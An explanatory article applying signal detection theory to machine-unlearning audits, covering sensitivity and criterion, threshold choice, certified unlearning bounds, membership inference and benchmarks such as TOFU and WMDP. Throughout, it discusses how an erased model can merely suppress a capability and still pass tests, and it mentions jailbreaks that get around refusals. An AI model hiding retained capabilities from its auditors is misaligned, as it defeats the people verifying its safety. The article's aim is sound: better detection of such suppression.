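# Using signal detection theory to tell whether a removed AI capability is gone or only hidden

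## Signal detection theory and what "gone" and "hidden" mean

Machine unlearning, also called erasure, is an attempt to make a trained AI model lose something it learned, such as a person's private details, the text of a novel, knowledge useful for making weapons, or the ability to draw a certain kind of picture. The attempt counts as erasure whether or not it succeeds. Success is hard to establish because an erased model that fails every question on a topic may have lost the capability (removal) or may still have it without showing it in ordinary use (suppression). Later tests often recover material that seemed to be missing in an earlier test.

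Signal detection theory is a statistical account of decisions made on noisy evidence. Psychologists and statisticians developed its modern form in the early 1950s, and medical researchers later adopted its methods to evaluate diagnostic tests. It separates how well an observer can tell two states apart from how readily the observer says yes, while a plain score combines the two. A model that has lost a capability and a model that is hiding it can therefore get the same plain score, and signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish them.

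### Why developers erase, and how

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) cite Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, and the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. Retraining a model from scratch without the disputed data would address such complaints, but it is too expensive to do for every request.

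Safety is another reason to remove a capability. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that erasing the dangerous knowledge offers more protection, because a jailbroken model can't output knowledge it no longer contains.

Five methods recur in the literature. Each works from a forget set, the data or questions that represent what is to go.

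- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, fine-tunes a language model so that its internal activations on the unwanted text move toward a random vector, while its activations on other text stay close to the original. It was still a baseline in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).
- Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. It is a gentler form of gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse and tends to wreck the rest of the model.
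- "I don't know" training fine-tunes a model to answer questions from the forget set with a profession of ignorance.
- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes an image generator so that a prompt naming the concept steers the picture away from it.
- Unified Concept Editing (UCE) recalculates the weights that link a prompt's words to the image, in one step and without further training, so that the concept's name acts like some other word.

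Two benchmarks for language models also come up repeatedly. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on the whole set, then tested whether erasure methods could make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. WMDP, by Li and colleagues, consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, chosen to be closely related to hazardous knowledge without revealing it. CUT, an early version of RMU, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by only a point and a half.

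Researchers disagree about whether a fall like that amounts to removal. Li and colleagues present RMU as a way of removing hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues sort methods by their intended effect, and they classify RMU as suppression, along with "I don't know" training, and NPO as removal. They add that several removal methods may only suppress in practice, so a method's stated aim is not enough to establish what it did to a given model.

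Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require true removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression at the output. The second suggestion conflicts with the safety argument for erasure, because a clever enough prompt may reach knowledge that is still in the model. Erasure would then have the same weakness as the refusals it was supposed to improve on.

### Two distributions and a cut

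*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains the theory with a memory test. A person studies 25 faces, then sees them again mixed with 25 new ones and says whether each face is old or new. Every face feels familiar to some degree. Old faces feel more familiar on average, but the feeling is noisy, so a new face sometimes seems familiar and an old one sometimes seems unfamiliar. On a plot of familiarity from weak to strong, the new faces form one bell curve and the old faces form another, further to the right and overlapping the first.

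Because the curves overlap, no rule classifies every face correctly. The person chooses a cut and calls everything above it old. The share of old faces above the cut is the hit rate, H, and the old faces below it are misses. The share of new faces above the cut is the false-alarm rate, F. Lowering the cut raises both rates and raising it lowers both, but the curves don't move.

The distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the cut, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, is the criterion, c, also known as response bias. If the curves are normal and equally wide, both follow from the two rates:

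d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the states apart. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to say yes, and a negative c means the observer says yes readily.

Wixted compares two people who take the face test. One has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 and gets 84% of the faces right. The other has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50 and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good despite the difference in accuracy. They differ in the criterion, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second, who says "old" on weaker evidence. Wixted also warns against testing with items from one state only, which is still common in research. Someone who sees only old faces and calls them all old may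 have a perfect memory or none. Erasure studies that report accuracy only on the forget set have the same problem, because a hit rate without a false-alarm rate is not enough to determine d′ or c.

Moving the cut through every possible position and plotting H against F at each one gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation and does not depend on any single cut. It also has a concrete meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen old face feels more familiar than a randomly chosen new one. In a forced choice, where the person sees one face of each kind and picks the old one, the AUC is therefore the expected share of correct answers. With equal variances the difference between the two feelings has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so

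AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of z.

When the two distributions have unequal variances, d′ depends on where the observer sets the cut. Suppose that the familiarity of new faces has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that of old faces has mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5. A cut at 1 gives H = 0.75 and F = 0.16, so the formula gives a d′ of about 1.7. A cut at 3 gives H = 0.25 and F = 0.001, so d′ rises to about 2.3, even though the observer has only become more cautious and is no better at telling old faces from new. The AUC is 0.87 in both cases, which is one reason why applied fields prefer it.

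### The same hit rate with opposite meanings

Now suppose the observer is a language model that answers yes or no to statements on some topic, half of them true and half false. A hit is a yes to a true statement, and a false alarm is a yes to a false one. Before erasure, the model has d′ = 2 and c = 0.

Suppose that a developer's erasure method only makes the model less willing to accept statements, raising the criterion c to 2. The average true statement lies one standard deviation above the midpoint and the average false statement one below it, so the criterion is one standard deviation above the average true statement and three above the average false one. The model accepts 16% of the true statements and about 0.1% of the false ones. Suppose instead that the method destroys the knowledge. Then d′ is 0, true and false statements produce the same distribution of evidence, and a model with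 a criterion of 1 accepts 16% of each.

| Model | d′ | c | Yes to true statements (H) | Yes to false statements (F) | Correct in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 92% |
| After suppression | 2 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 92% |
| After removal | 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |

On a test made up only of true statements, both models' scores fall from 84% to 16%. Testing them on false statements reveals the difference between them, and so does a forced choice between a true statement and a false one. In the forced choice, the suppressed model is right 92% of the time, exactly as before the erasure, while the other model is right about half the time, as it would be by guessing.

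Yes-or-no answers lose even this information when suppression is strong. With d′ = 2 and c = 4, the model says yes to about one true statement in 740 and to almost no false ones. A test with a hundred statements of each kind will most likely record no yes answers, and a sufficiently reluctant model with no knowledge will produce the same result. The formula for d′ then fails, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction, which Wixted describes, replaces a rate of zero in N trials with 0.5/N. Here that makes both H and F 0.005, so d′ = 0 for both models, which wrongly suggests that the first model's knowledge has been removed.

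Forced-choice tests also have weaknesses. A model may favour whichever option comes first, which reintroduces response bias unless the tester varies the order. Averaging can also hide differences between facts. If erasure reduces d′ to 0 for half of the facts on a topic and leaves it at 2 for the other half, forced-choice accuracy is 71%. An analyst might read that as a uniform, weak d′ of about 0.8, although half of the knowledge is untouched. Finally, a d′ calculated from a model's answers can miss information inside the model. A method like RMU, which scrambles activations on the way to the output, could reduce forced-choice accuracy to chance while earlier layers still carry the information.

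A criterion shift this clean is easy to produce in a real network. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with image classifiers in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*. The last layer of such a classifier computes a score for each class, z_k(x) = w_k·φ(x) + b_k. (This z is unrelated to the z in the formulas above.) The features φ(x) describe the image, the weights w_k pick out what is typical of class k, and the constant b_k raises or lowers the score for that class by the same amount for every image. The classifier names the class with the highest score.

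Zheng and colleagues took a classifier trained on ten classes of small photographs and subtracted 15 from the constant term in one class's score. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.2% to 0%, while accuracy on the others rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%. This is an excellent erasure by the usual measures, but the images still rank exactly as before on the "forgotten" class's score, because every image's score fell by the same 15. The ROC curve for that score is therefore unchanged, and adding 15 back restores the original classifier. Zheng and colleagues use the example to show that the metrics are weak and don't recommend it as a method.

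Work on language models has begun to use d′ and c directly. For instance, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found two models that were almost equally accurate at deciding when to use a tool, although one seldom used it and the other used it on most examples. No study appears to have fitted d′ and c to a capability that someone tried to erase. Research on erasure uses ROC curves and thresholds instead, and has to infer d′ and c from them.

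### The model and the audit

Any test of a model with an erased capability involves two observers. The model receives a question and either answers it or withholds the answer. The audit, which includes the questions, software and human judgment, takes in the model's behaviour and produces a verdict on the model. Each observer has its own sensitivity and criterion, so the term "misses" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether they are the model's or the audit's.

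From here on, "signal" means that the capability is present in the model. Residual capability is whatever remains of a capability after erasure, and the audit's task is to detect it. A hit is when the audit reports residual capability in a model that has some, and a false alarm is when it reports residual capability in a model that has none. A miss is when it certifies that the capability is gone from a model that still has it. When the theory describes the model's own answers, as in the table above, the two states are instead true and false statements.

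The two models with the 16% hit rate show how the levels connect. An audit could put only true statements to a model and declare the capability gone if the model accepts fewer than 20% of them. Given enough statements, the audit passes both models, which is a miss for the suppressed one. With a stricter threshold of 10%, it fails both, which is a false alarm for the other. The audit's own d′ is zero because both models have the same hit rate, so making it stricter only trades one error for the other.

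If the audit instead uses a hundred forced choices, the model without the knowledge will score about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the suppressed model about 92%, with a standard deviation of 3. Any threshold between 65% and 80% separates them almost perfectly. Faint traces of knowledge are harder to detect. A residual d′ of 0.2 gives 55.6% correct, which is about one standard deviation above chance with a hundred choices and three and a half with a thousand, so an audit can often become more sensitive by asking more questions. The best threshold then depends on how often erasure fails and how serious each kind of error is.

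### Gone, compared with what?

In the worked example, a model with no knowledge scores 50% in a forced choice. Real questions have no such fixed baseline, because a well-read person can guess some of the answers on a topic they have never studied. Maini and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers match the wording of the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.98 after learning about the invented authors. It had already scored 0.36 before learning about any of them, presumably because the questions themselves supply names and phrasing.

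"Gone" therefore needs a standard of comparison, usually a reference model trained in the same way but without the material in question. Ren and colleagues define the aim of unlearning as finding, among the output distributions that an erasure method can reach, the one closest to p*, the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set. On this definition, a capability is gone when the erased model behaves like one that never had it.

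TOFU makes the comparison practical, because fine-tuning a model on the remaining authors alone takes little compute. For each question on the forget set, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability that a model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded right one. This truth ratio resembles a forced choice, because a general unwillingness to answer lowers both probabilities and tends to cancel out. They then compare the erased model's ratios with the reference model's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high p-value means the test found no clear difference. When they compared a model that had learned the forget set with one that had not, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

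*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, counts a p-value above 0.05 on this test as meaningful forgetting. This rule is lenient on small forget sets. A set covering two authors has 40 questions, and with 40 ratios from each model, the distributions must differ by about 0.30 at some point for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. A pass on the smaller set may therefore show only that the test had little sensitivity. A failure there is more informative, and the erasure methods that Maini and colleagues tried did fail. On the two-author task, no erased Llama-2-7B had a p-value above 0.01.

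Erasure can also push a model past the reference. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) measures residual knowledge in image classifiers on a scale where a retrained model scores exactly 1. The original models scored above 1, while models erased with gradient ascent and with a method that damps the weights most important to the forget set both scored below 1. A model that does worse than ignorance would explain differs from one that never learned, and its odd behaviour may reveal what its developer tried to erase.

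Maini and colleagues point out that two reference models trained on the same remaining data with different random seeds can give different probabilities to the forgotten answers. In signal detection terms, the audit needs the whole no-signal distribution, and one reference model is a single draw from it. A 2023 unlearning competition dealt with this by repeating both the training and the unlearning more than 500 times, which Maini and colleagues rule out for large language models as too expensive.

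The reference model also shows why reluctance to name a class does not prove suppression. Zheng and colleagues show that ordinary training on the remaining classes pushes down the constant b_k of any class absent from the data. A classifier retrained from scratch without the class will therefore tend to have a low constant too, and its criterion may look much like that of a classifier whose owner lowered the constant by hand. Only a measure of sensitivity, such as how well the class score still ranks the images, can distinguish the two.

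For hazardous knowledge in large models there is usually no reference model, since nobody retrains a large model without virology to measure how it would score. Li and colleagues instead compare WMDP scores with the 25% expected from guessing. A reference model that had never studied dangerous pathogens but knew general biology could probably rule out some wrong options and beat 25%. An erased model that scores 35% might therefore know no more than this reference model, and one that scores 25% might have been pushed below the reference model's score.

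## What theory says about proving removal and setting the threshold

Decision theory gives a rule for setting an audit's threshold based on how often erasure fails and how harmful each kind of error is. Privacy researchers try to prove limits on what any test could find in an erased model. Both fields use hit rates and false-alarm rates, so results from one apply to the other.

### The best threshold

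Suppose an audit gives an erased model the score x. The auditor should report residual capability when staying silent has the higher expected cost. Silence does harm only if the capability is present, so its expected cost is P(present | x) times the cost of a miss. A report does harm only if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is P(absent | x) times the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "present" after seeing x are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score x is when the capability is present than when it is absent. Putting these together, the auditor should say "present" whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

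β = [P(absent) / P(present)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If the two distributions of scores are normal and equally wide, and x counts standard deviations from the midpoint between their peaks, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is simply d′ times x. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β / d′

Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.95, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.33, and 80% of erased models retain the capability. Out of 1,000 erased models, 800 have the capability and 200 are clean. With the cut at the midpoint (c = 0), the test catches 87.8% of the 800 and misses 98. It also correctly clears 176 of the 200 clean models. The auditor therefore certifies 274 models as free of the capability, but 98 of them, or about 36%, still have it. This share is high even though the test is good, because so few of the models tested are clean.

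Now suppose a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as ten. Then β is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and c is about −1.59. The test catches 99.7% of the retained capabilities, all but two or three of the 800, but it also flags about 66% of the clean models. Only about 3% of the certificates are wrong. The total loss falls from about 1,004 units at c = 0 to 157. Assuming that erasure always fails and rejecting every model untested would give a loss of 200, so even a test with an AUC of 0.95 reduces the loss by only about a fifth.

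The best threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 20% of erased models retained the capability and the two kinds of error were weighted as before, the best c would be −0.39, which would catch 94% of retained capabilities and flag 22% of clean models. With the original base rate and a weak test, say one with a d′ of 0.5, the best c would be −7.4. Almost no score falls below that, so the auditor would do best to ignore the test and reject every model.

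Base rates for erasure are largely guesswork, and few developers have quantified how bad a miss is. Yet any threshold an auditor chooses implies a judgment about both. If 80% of models retain the capability, a threshold at the midpoint is optimal only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which is a strange judgment to make about knowledge useful for making weapons. A threshold taken from an image classifier, or fitted on a pool of models with known training, is likewise optimal only for some combination of the base rate and how bad each error is.

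### Fixing one error rate

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed an alternative that doesn't require knowing the base rates or how bad each kind of error is. The tester limits how often one kind of error may occur, then makes the other as rare as possible. Their 1933 lemma shows that a likelihood-ratio test does this best, so the only remaining choice is which error to limit, and that choice matters a great deal for the test above.

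| Threshold rule | c | Retained capabilities caught | Clean models flagged | "Absent" verdicts that are wrong | Cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 36% | 1,004 |
| Lowest expected cost | −1.59 | 99.7% | 66% | 3% | 157 |
| Misses fixed at 1% | −1.16 | 99% | 50% | 7% | 180 |
| False alarms fixed at 1% | 1.16 | 50% | 1% | 67% | 4,002 |

Statisticians conventionally fix the rate at which a test wrongly rejects its null hypothesis, the default assumption. If the null hypothesis is that the capability is gone, a strict significance level protects developers from unfair accusations but misses half of the retained capabilities. An auditor worried about hazardous knowledge should instead make the null hypothesis that the capability is still present, and require evidence of removal.

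Privacy researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate at a very low value. Their main tool is the membership inference attack, which takes a model and a record, such as one person's photograph, and guesses whether the model was trained on that record. The low rate matters because members, the people whose records were used in training, are often rare among those an attacker might ask about. If one person in a thousand is a member, an attack with a d′ of 2.33 and a false-alarm rate of 1% finds the member half the time and wrongly names about ten other people, so fewer than 5% of the people it names are members. An average measure such as AUC can also hide severe harm to a few people. An attack that recognises 1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.505. The hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower would show this harm.

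*Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) turns this into a criterion for single records. It measures a record's privacy risk as ln(H/F), the logarithm of the hit rate over the false-alarm rate, and proposes that an erased record's risk under a strong attack should stay below a small value such as 0.01. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack's hit rate could then be at most 1.01%.

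However, a failed attack is weak evidence of erasure. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SMI* that a membership attack learns to separate training records from records the model never saw, and then has to judge erased records, which may resemble neither. Their bound on the attack's error includes a term that grows with this mismatch. They propose instead estimating what proportion of the erased records' internal features look like those of unseen records. Their method models erased records as a mixture of training and unseen records, which fits awkwardly with their argument that erased records are a distinct kind.

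*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) notes that retraining does not always get the lowest attack score. Some records are easy to classify whether or not the model trained on them, and an attack may misclassify them as members. To cancel this bias, Tu and colleagues use each record in some runs as one to forget and in others as one the model never saw. For each role, they average the attacker's rate of saying "forgotten" over all the ways of dividing the data, then subtract the second average from the first. The difference, H − F, is the attacker's advantage, and it is exactly zero for a retrained model. If the evidence forms two normal curves of equal width, the largest possible advantage is 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, or 0.38 when d′ is 1.

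### A limit on every possible test

All of these tests leave open the possibility that a better one would succeed. Certified unlearning tries to close that gap with a proof. Its starting point is the distribution of reference models that retraining with different random seeds would produce. Training on everything and then erasing produces a distribution of models too. An erasure method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models,

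P(erased model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two kinds of model exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. The definition comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result.

To see what this means for an audit, let S be all the models that some test would flag. The left side is then the test's hit rate and the probability on the right is its false-alarm rate. What the test detects here is that a model once contained the forget set and went through erasure, which is different from detecting a capability. Applying the exchanged inequality to the models that the test clears gives a second limit:

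H ≤ e^ε F + δ

H ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − F)

No test's ROC curve can rise above these two lines. With δ = 0, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can have a hit rate of at most 1.1% when ε = 0.1, 2.7% when ε = 1, and 99.3% when ε = 5. At ε = 1, the AUC also cannot exceed 0.73. At ε = 5, the guarantee still holds but rules out almost no test.

The ceiling applies to any test that starts from the model and ends in a verdict, whether it is a set of questions, a probe of the model's activations, or a week of further training followed by questions. A proof with a small ε would therefore cover all such tests in advance, while even a long series of recovery attempts covers only some of them.

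The same guarantee can take a form closer to signal detection theory. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, describe the contest between test and model by a trade-off function, which gives the lowest achievable miss rate for each false-alarm rate. This is the Neyman–Pearson problem solved at every level, and plotting one minus its value gives the ROC curve of the best possible test. Their certificate requires the two kinds of model to be at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions of width 1 whose means differ by a set amount. They call this amount ε, but the usual symbol μ avoids confusion with the ε above. The best test between two such distributions has

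H = Φ(z(F) + μ)

which is the equal-variance ROC curve with d′ = μ. The parameter μ is therefore the d′ of the best test that the guarantee allows. With μ = 1, a test with 1% false alarms can reach a hit rate of 9%, and the AUC is at most 0.76.

μ also has a geometric meaning. Suppose an erasure method leaves the model's weights a distance Δ from the weights retraining would have produced, and the developer then adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to every weight in both models. The best test for telling the models apart measures position along the line joining the two original points, and its d′ is Δ/σ. A developer can lower μ by approximating retraining more closely or by adding more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

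The two forms of guarantee treat rare errors differently. For two normal curves with d′ = 1, the ratio H/F is about 9 at a false-alarm rate of 1% and about 18 at 0.1%. It grows without limit as F falls, so no finite ε with δ = 0 can describe normal noise. In an earlier analysis that used the ε form, removing a single record accurately required at least two correction steps. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the ε form and normal noise.

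### What the certificates assume

Pandey and colleagues need only one step of Newton's method to correct the model. The step uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced, and they then add normally distributed noise to mask the remaining error. Their proof allows a model to have about as many parameters as there are training records, a setting where earlier proofs fail even for ridge regression, one of the simplest statistical models.

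The assumptions are nonetheless narrow. The model must be a regularised generalised linear model, such as regularised linear or logistic regression, and the records must be independent draws from a distribution of matching form. The certificate holds with high probability over datasets, so it may fail for some. The number of records to remove must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the total, and the fourth root of a million is only about 32. The reference is a retrained model with the same kind of noise added, which may differ from the model a developer would deploy.

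Most certificates assume that the training loss is convex, with a single lowest point that both retraining and erasure move toward. Deep networks break this assumption. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) count only a handful of recent methods with guarantees for truly non-convex losses. They test two of these, along with several heuristic methods without guarantees.

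In each run of the audit, the researchers choose half of a pool of data batches at random, train a model on those batches and the retained data, and then apply the erasure method to remove the chosen batches. The auditor then examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were chosen, skipping the uncertain ones. If erasure works perfectly, about half of the guesses are right. If the share of correct guesses is reliably above half, the excess gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor also knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, which makes the attack stronger than most real ones.

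The lower bounds on ε were very small for the two certified methods, noisy fine-tuning with clipped weights and a method that rewinds training to an earlier checkpoint. They often exceeded 50 or 60 for gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retained data and other heuristics. Since an ε of 5 already permits near-perfect detection, those heuristics offer no meaningful protection under the definition. The exact values are less informative, because the attainable bound rises with the number of batches the auditor guesses at once. The small bounds are consistent with the certificates but don't confirm them, since a weak auditor would also get a bound near zero for a bad method. The test covers only guarantees with δ = 0.

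Another certificate comes closer to covering the removal of a capability. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) studies which samples a developer should delete to remove a whole domain, such as toxic language, from a dataset. The edited data must be easy to tell apart from the unwanted domain (a large d′) and hard to tell apart from the wanted one (a small d′), where d′ is the separation between two Gaussians used as a benchmark. The exact results cover families of distributions with convenient formulas, such as normal distributions with shifted means and Poisson distributions, but real text belongs to none of these. The method guarantees that the average of every bounded loss on the edited data stays close to its average on the wanted domain, and that the average of at least one such loss differs by a set minimum between the edited data and the unwanted domain.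 This guarantee applies to the data a model will learn from, so it doesn't certify a model that has already learned the unwanted material.

### Estimating ε by repeated training

Without a proof, researchers can estimate ε from the errors of tests. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest exercise of this kind, the 2023 unlearning competition. Its 1,121 teams received a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, and had to remove the influence of some people's photographs within about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

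The organisers applied each method 512 times with different random seeds and compared the results with 512 retrained models. They recorded each model's confidence in the correct answer for every photograph in the forget set. This gave two sets of 512 numbers for each photograph, and they searched for the threshold that best separated the two sets.

Their null hypothesis is that the model went through erasure, so a false positive in their terms is an erased model that the test takes for a retrained one. In the terms used here that is a miss, and their false negative is a false alarm. After conversion, their estimate is

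ε̂ = max{ ln[(H − δ)/F], ln[(1 − F − δ)/(1 − H)] }

If a threshold flags 30% of the erased models and 10% of the retrained ones, then with δ = 0 the estimate ε̂ is the larger of ln(0.3/0.1) and ln(0.9/0.7), which is about 1.1. The first term is then the same ln(H/F) that measures privacy risk for single records. The organisers kept the largest estimate over all thresholds, because a poor test's failure is weak evidence of erasure. Each photograph earned points that halved with every additional 0.5 of ε̂, and the final score also penalised lost accuracy.

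A single threshold was often not enough, because some erasure methods produced confidences with about the same centre as the retrained models' but a narrower spread. When two normal curves have unequal widths, the likelihood ratio crosses β at two points instead of one, so the best rule flags everything inside an interval or everything outside it. The organisers therefore also tried pairs of thresholds. A test with only one threshold would have missed the difference and given a d′ that was too low.

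Several competition entries beat the established methods on this score, as one might expect when teams tune their methods to the metric used to rank them. The accuracy gap is a common measure that compares an erased model's accuracy on the forget set with a retrained model's. The more useful finding for auditors is that methods with similar gaps had very different scores, because two sets of models can have the same average accuracy while their confidences on individual photographs follow different distributions.

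The ε̂ from this procedure is a lower limit on the true ε, apart from sampling error, because it uses one number per photograph and simple thresholds. A small value means that these tests failed to distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, and Triantafillou and colleagues concede that an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining defeats the purpose of erasure unless its result carries over to new forget sets.

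### Which retrained model?

A guarantee that a model is similar to a retrained one also depends on what counts as retraining. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained a small image network, erased ten random photographs from it by four simple methods, and compared the results with retrained networks. They used kernel tests, which measure how similar samples are within and between groups, so they can detect differences that no single threshold would reveal.

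A two-sample test checks whether the erased and retrained models come from the same distribution. One version uses the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of H − e^ε F over all tests. This divergence is zero exactly when the guarantee holds with δ = 0, so the test can be run at ε = 0.1 as well as at ε = 0. Ribero and colleagues also tested two sets of models retrained from scratch without the ten photographs, one with half as many training steps and one with a different batch size (the number of images processed at a time).

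The table gives the share of repetitions in which each test rejected a method. The first test uses maximum mean discrepancy, a standard kernel statistic.

| Method | Two-sample test, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the kept data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning weights | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Damping the weights most important to the forget set | 100% | 10% | 100% |
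| Training on random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining with half as many steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retraining with a different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

At ε = 0, the two-sample test rejected every method, including both kinds of legitimate retraining, so as an audit of forgetting it had a 100% false-alarm rate on those retrained models. Oddly, at ε = 0.1 it rejected retraining with fewer steps every time but pruning only one time in ten. Another statistic, KALE, never rejected pruning, damping or random labels, even at ε = 0. The two-sample test's rejections were statistically correct, because models retrained by different procedures do have different distributions, but it would be wrong to read "different from this retrained model" as "still contains the forget set".

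Ribero and colleagues suggest that the proper null hypothesis is that the erased model matches one that some legitimate retraining recipe could produce, but nobody has a practical test for that. They instead use a three-sample test, which checks whether the erased model is closer to the original model than to the retrained one. Both kinds of retraining passed, as did the random-label erasure method, while the other three erasure methods failed. The test is lenient, because a model slightly more than halfway to the retrained one would pass with much of the original's information intact. The random-label result is therefore only weak evidence in that method's favour, and the three failures apply to deliberately simple versions of those methods.

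### Differences that are not capabilities

The retrained models in that experiment show that a difference need not come from the forgotten data. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) make the point more clearly in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, although they set out to show that erasure falls short. In their game, an adversary receives an erased model and a retrained one in random order and must tell which is which. This is a forced choice, so the success rate corresponds to an AUC. The adversary succeeded more than 60% of the time across several methods and sizes of forget set, or a d′ of at least 0.36. It always succeeded when the forget set was a whole class of images.

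The adversary also identified the output of a certified method for deep networks every time, at every noise level tested. This doesn't necessarily mean the certificate was false, because its ε may have been large, its assumptions may have failed for this network, and the adversary had the original model, which certificates of this kind don't take into account.

A theorem by Brimhall and colleagues shows that if training involves chance and the adversary has access to the original model, no deterministic erasure method can make an erased model indistinguishable from a retrained one. The adversary can run the method on the original model and check which of the two candidates matches the result exactly. This check relies on the model's exact weights rather than on what the model knows, so a method could remove every trace of the forgotten material and still fail.

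Ordinary use can also reveal erasure. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect erasure from either a language model's written answers or its internal activations just before the output. They used RMU and NPO for the erasure, and asked the models both WMDP questions about hazardous topics and MMLU questions about general ones. The classifiers could exceed 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the erased material, and erasure was easier to detect in larger models.

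Those detections pick up a side effect of the erasure procedure, so they should not count as hits for residual capability. RMU, for example, pushes activations toward a random vector, and there is no reason to expect that disturbance in a model that never learned the material. The classifier is also comparing erased models with the originals, so it flags the models that have lost at least some of their ability to answer, rather than those that have all of it. Used to detect the hazardous knowledge, it would flag the wrong models.

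Traces left by erasure can still do harm. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who knows a model has had something erased may try to work out what it was. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, likewise argue that an attacker may infer which topics a developer erased even when none of the knowledge can be retrieved. This may be as bad as a leak for a person who asked for deletion, but for a developer worried about weapons, an attacker learning that a model once knew some virology is much less serious than an attacker recovering it.

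*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) defines success according to the purpose of removal. Removing a bias requires the highest possible error on the forget set, while protecting privacy requires an error only as high as retraining would give, because an unusually bad answer on one person's record reveals that the record was in the training data. The paper's method for privacy saves copies of the model during erasure and returns to the one whose error on the forget set best matches the error on unseen examples of the same kind.

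### Capabilities that a guarantee allows

A model can also satisfy the definition and still have the capability. Retraining without the forget set satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 0, but the retrained model may still learn the capability from the remaining data. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* notes that language models can reproduce a memorised passage after its source document is removed, because overlapping text remains elsewhere in the training data. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* makes a similar argument about facts. Because a model may be able to infer an erased fact from related ones, the paper represents facts as a graph of linked statements with confidence scores.

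Exact retraining can even leak the forgotten data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack on language models that extracts the deleted data using the outputs of both the old and the retrained model, which are available when, for example, a developer has already published the old weights. The guarantee still holds for the new model, but it doesn't cover the old one, which is still in circulation.

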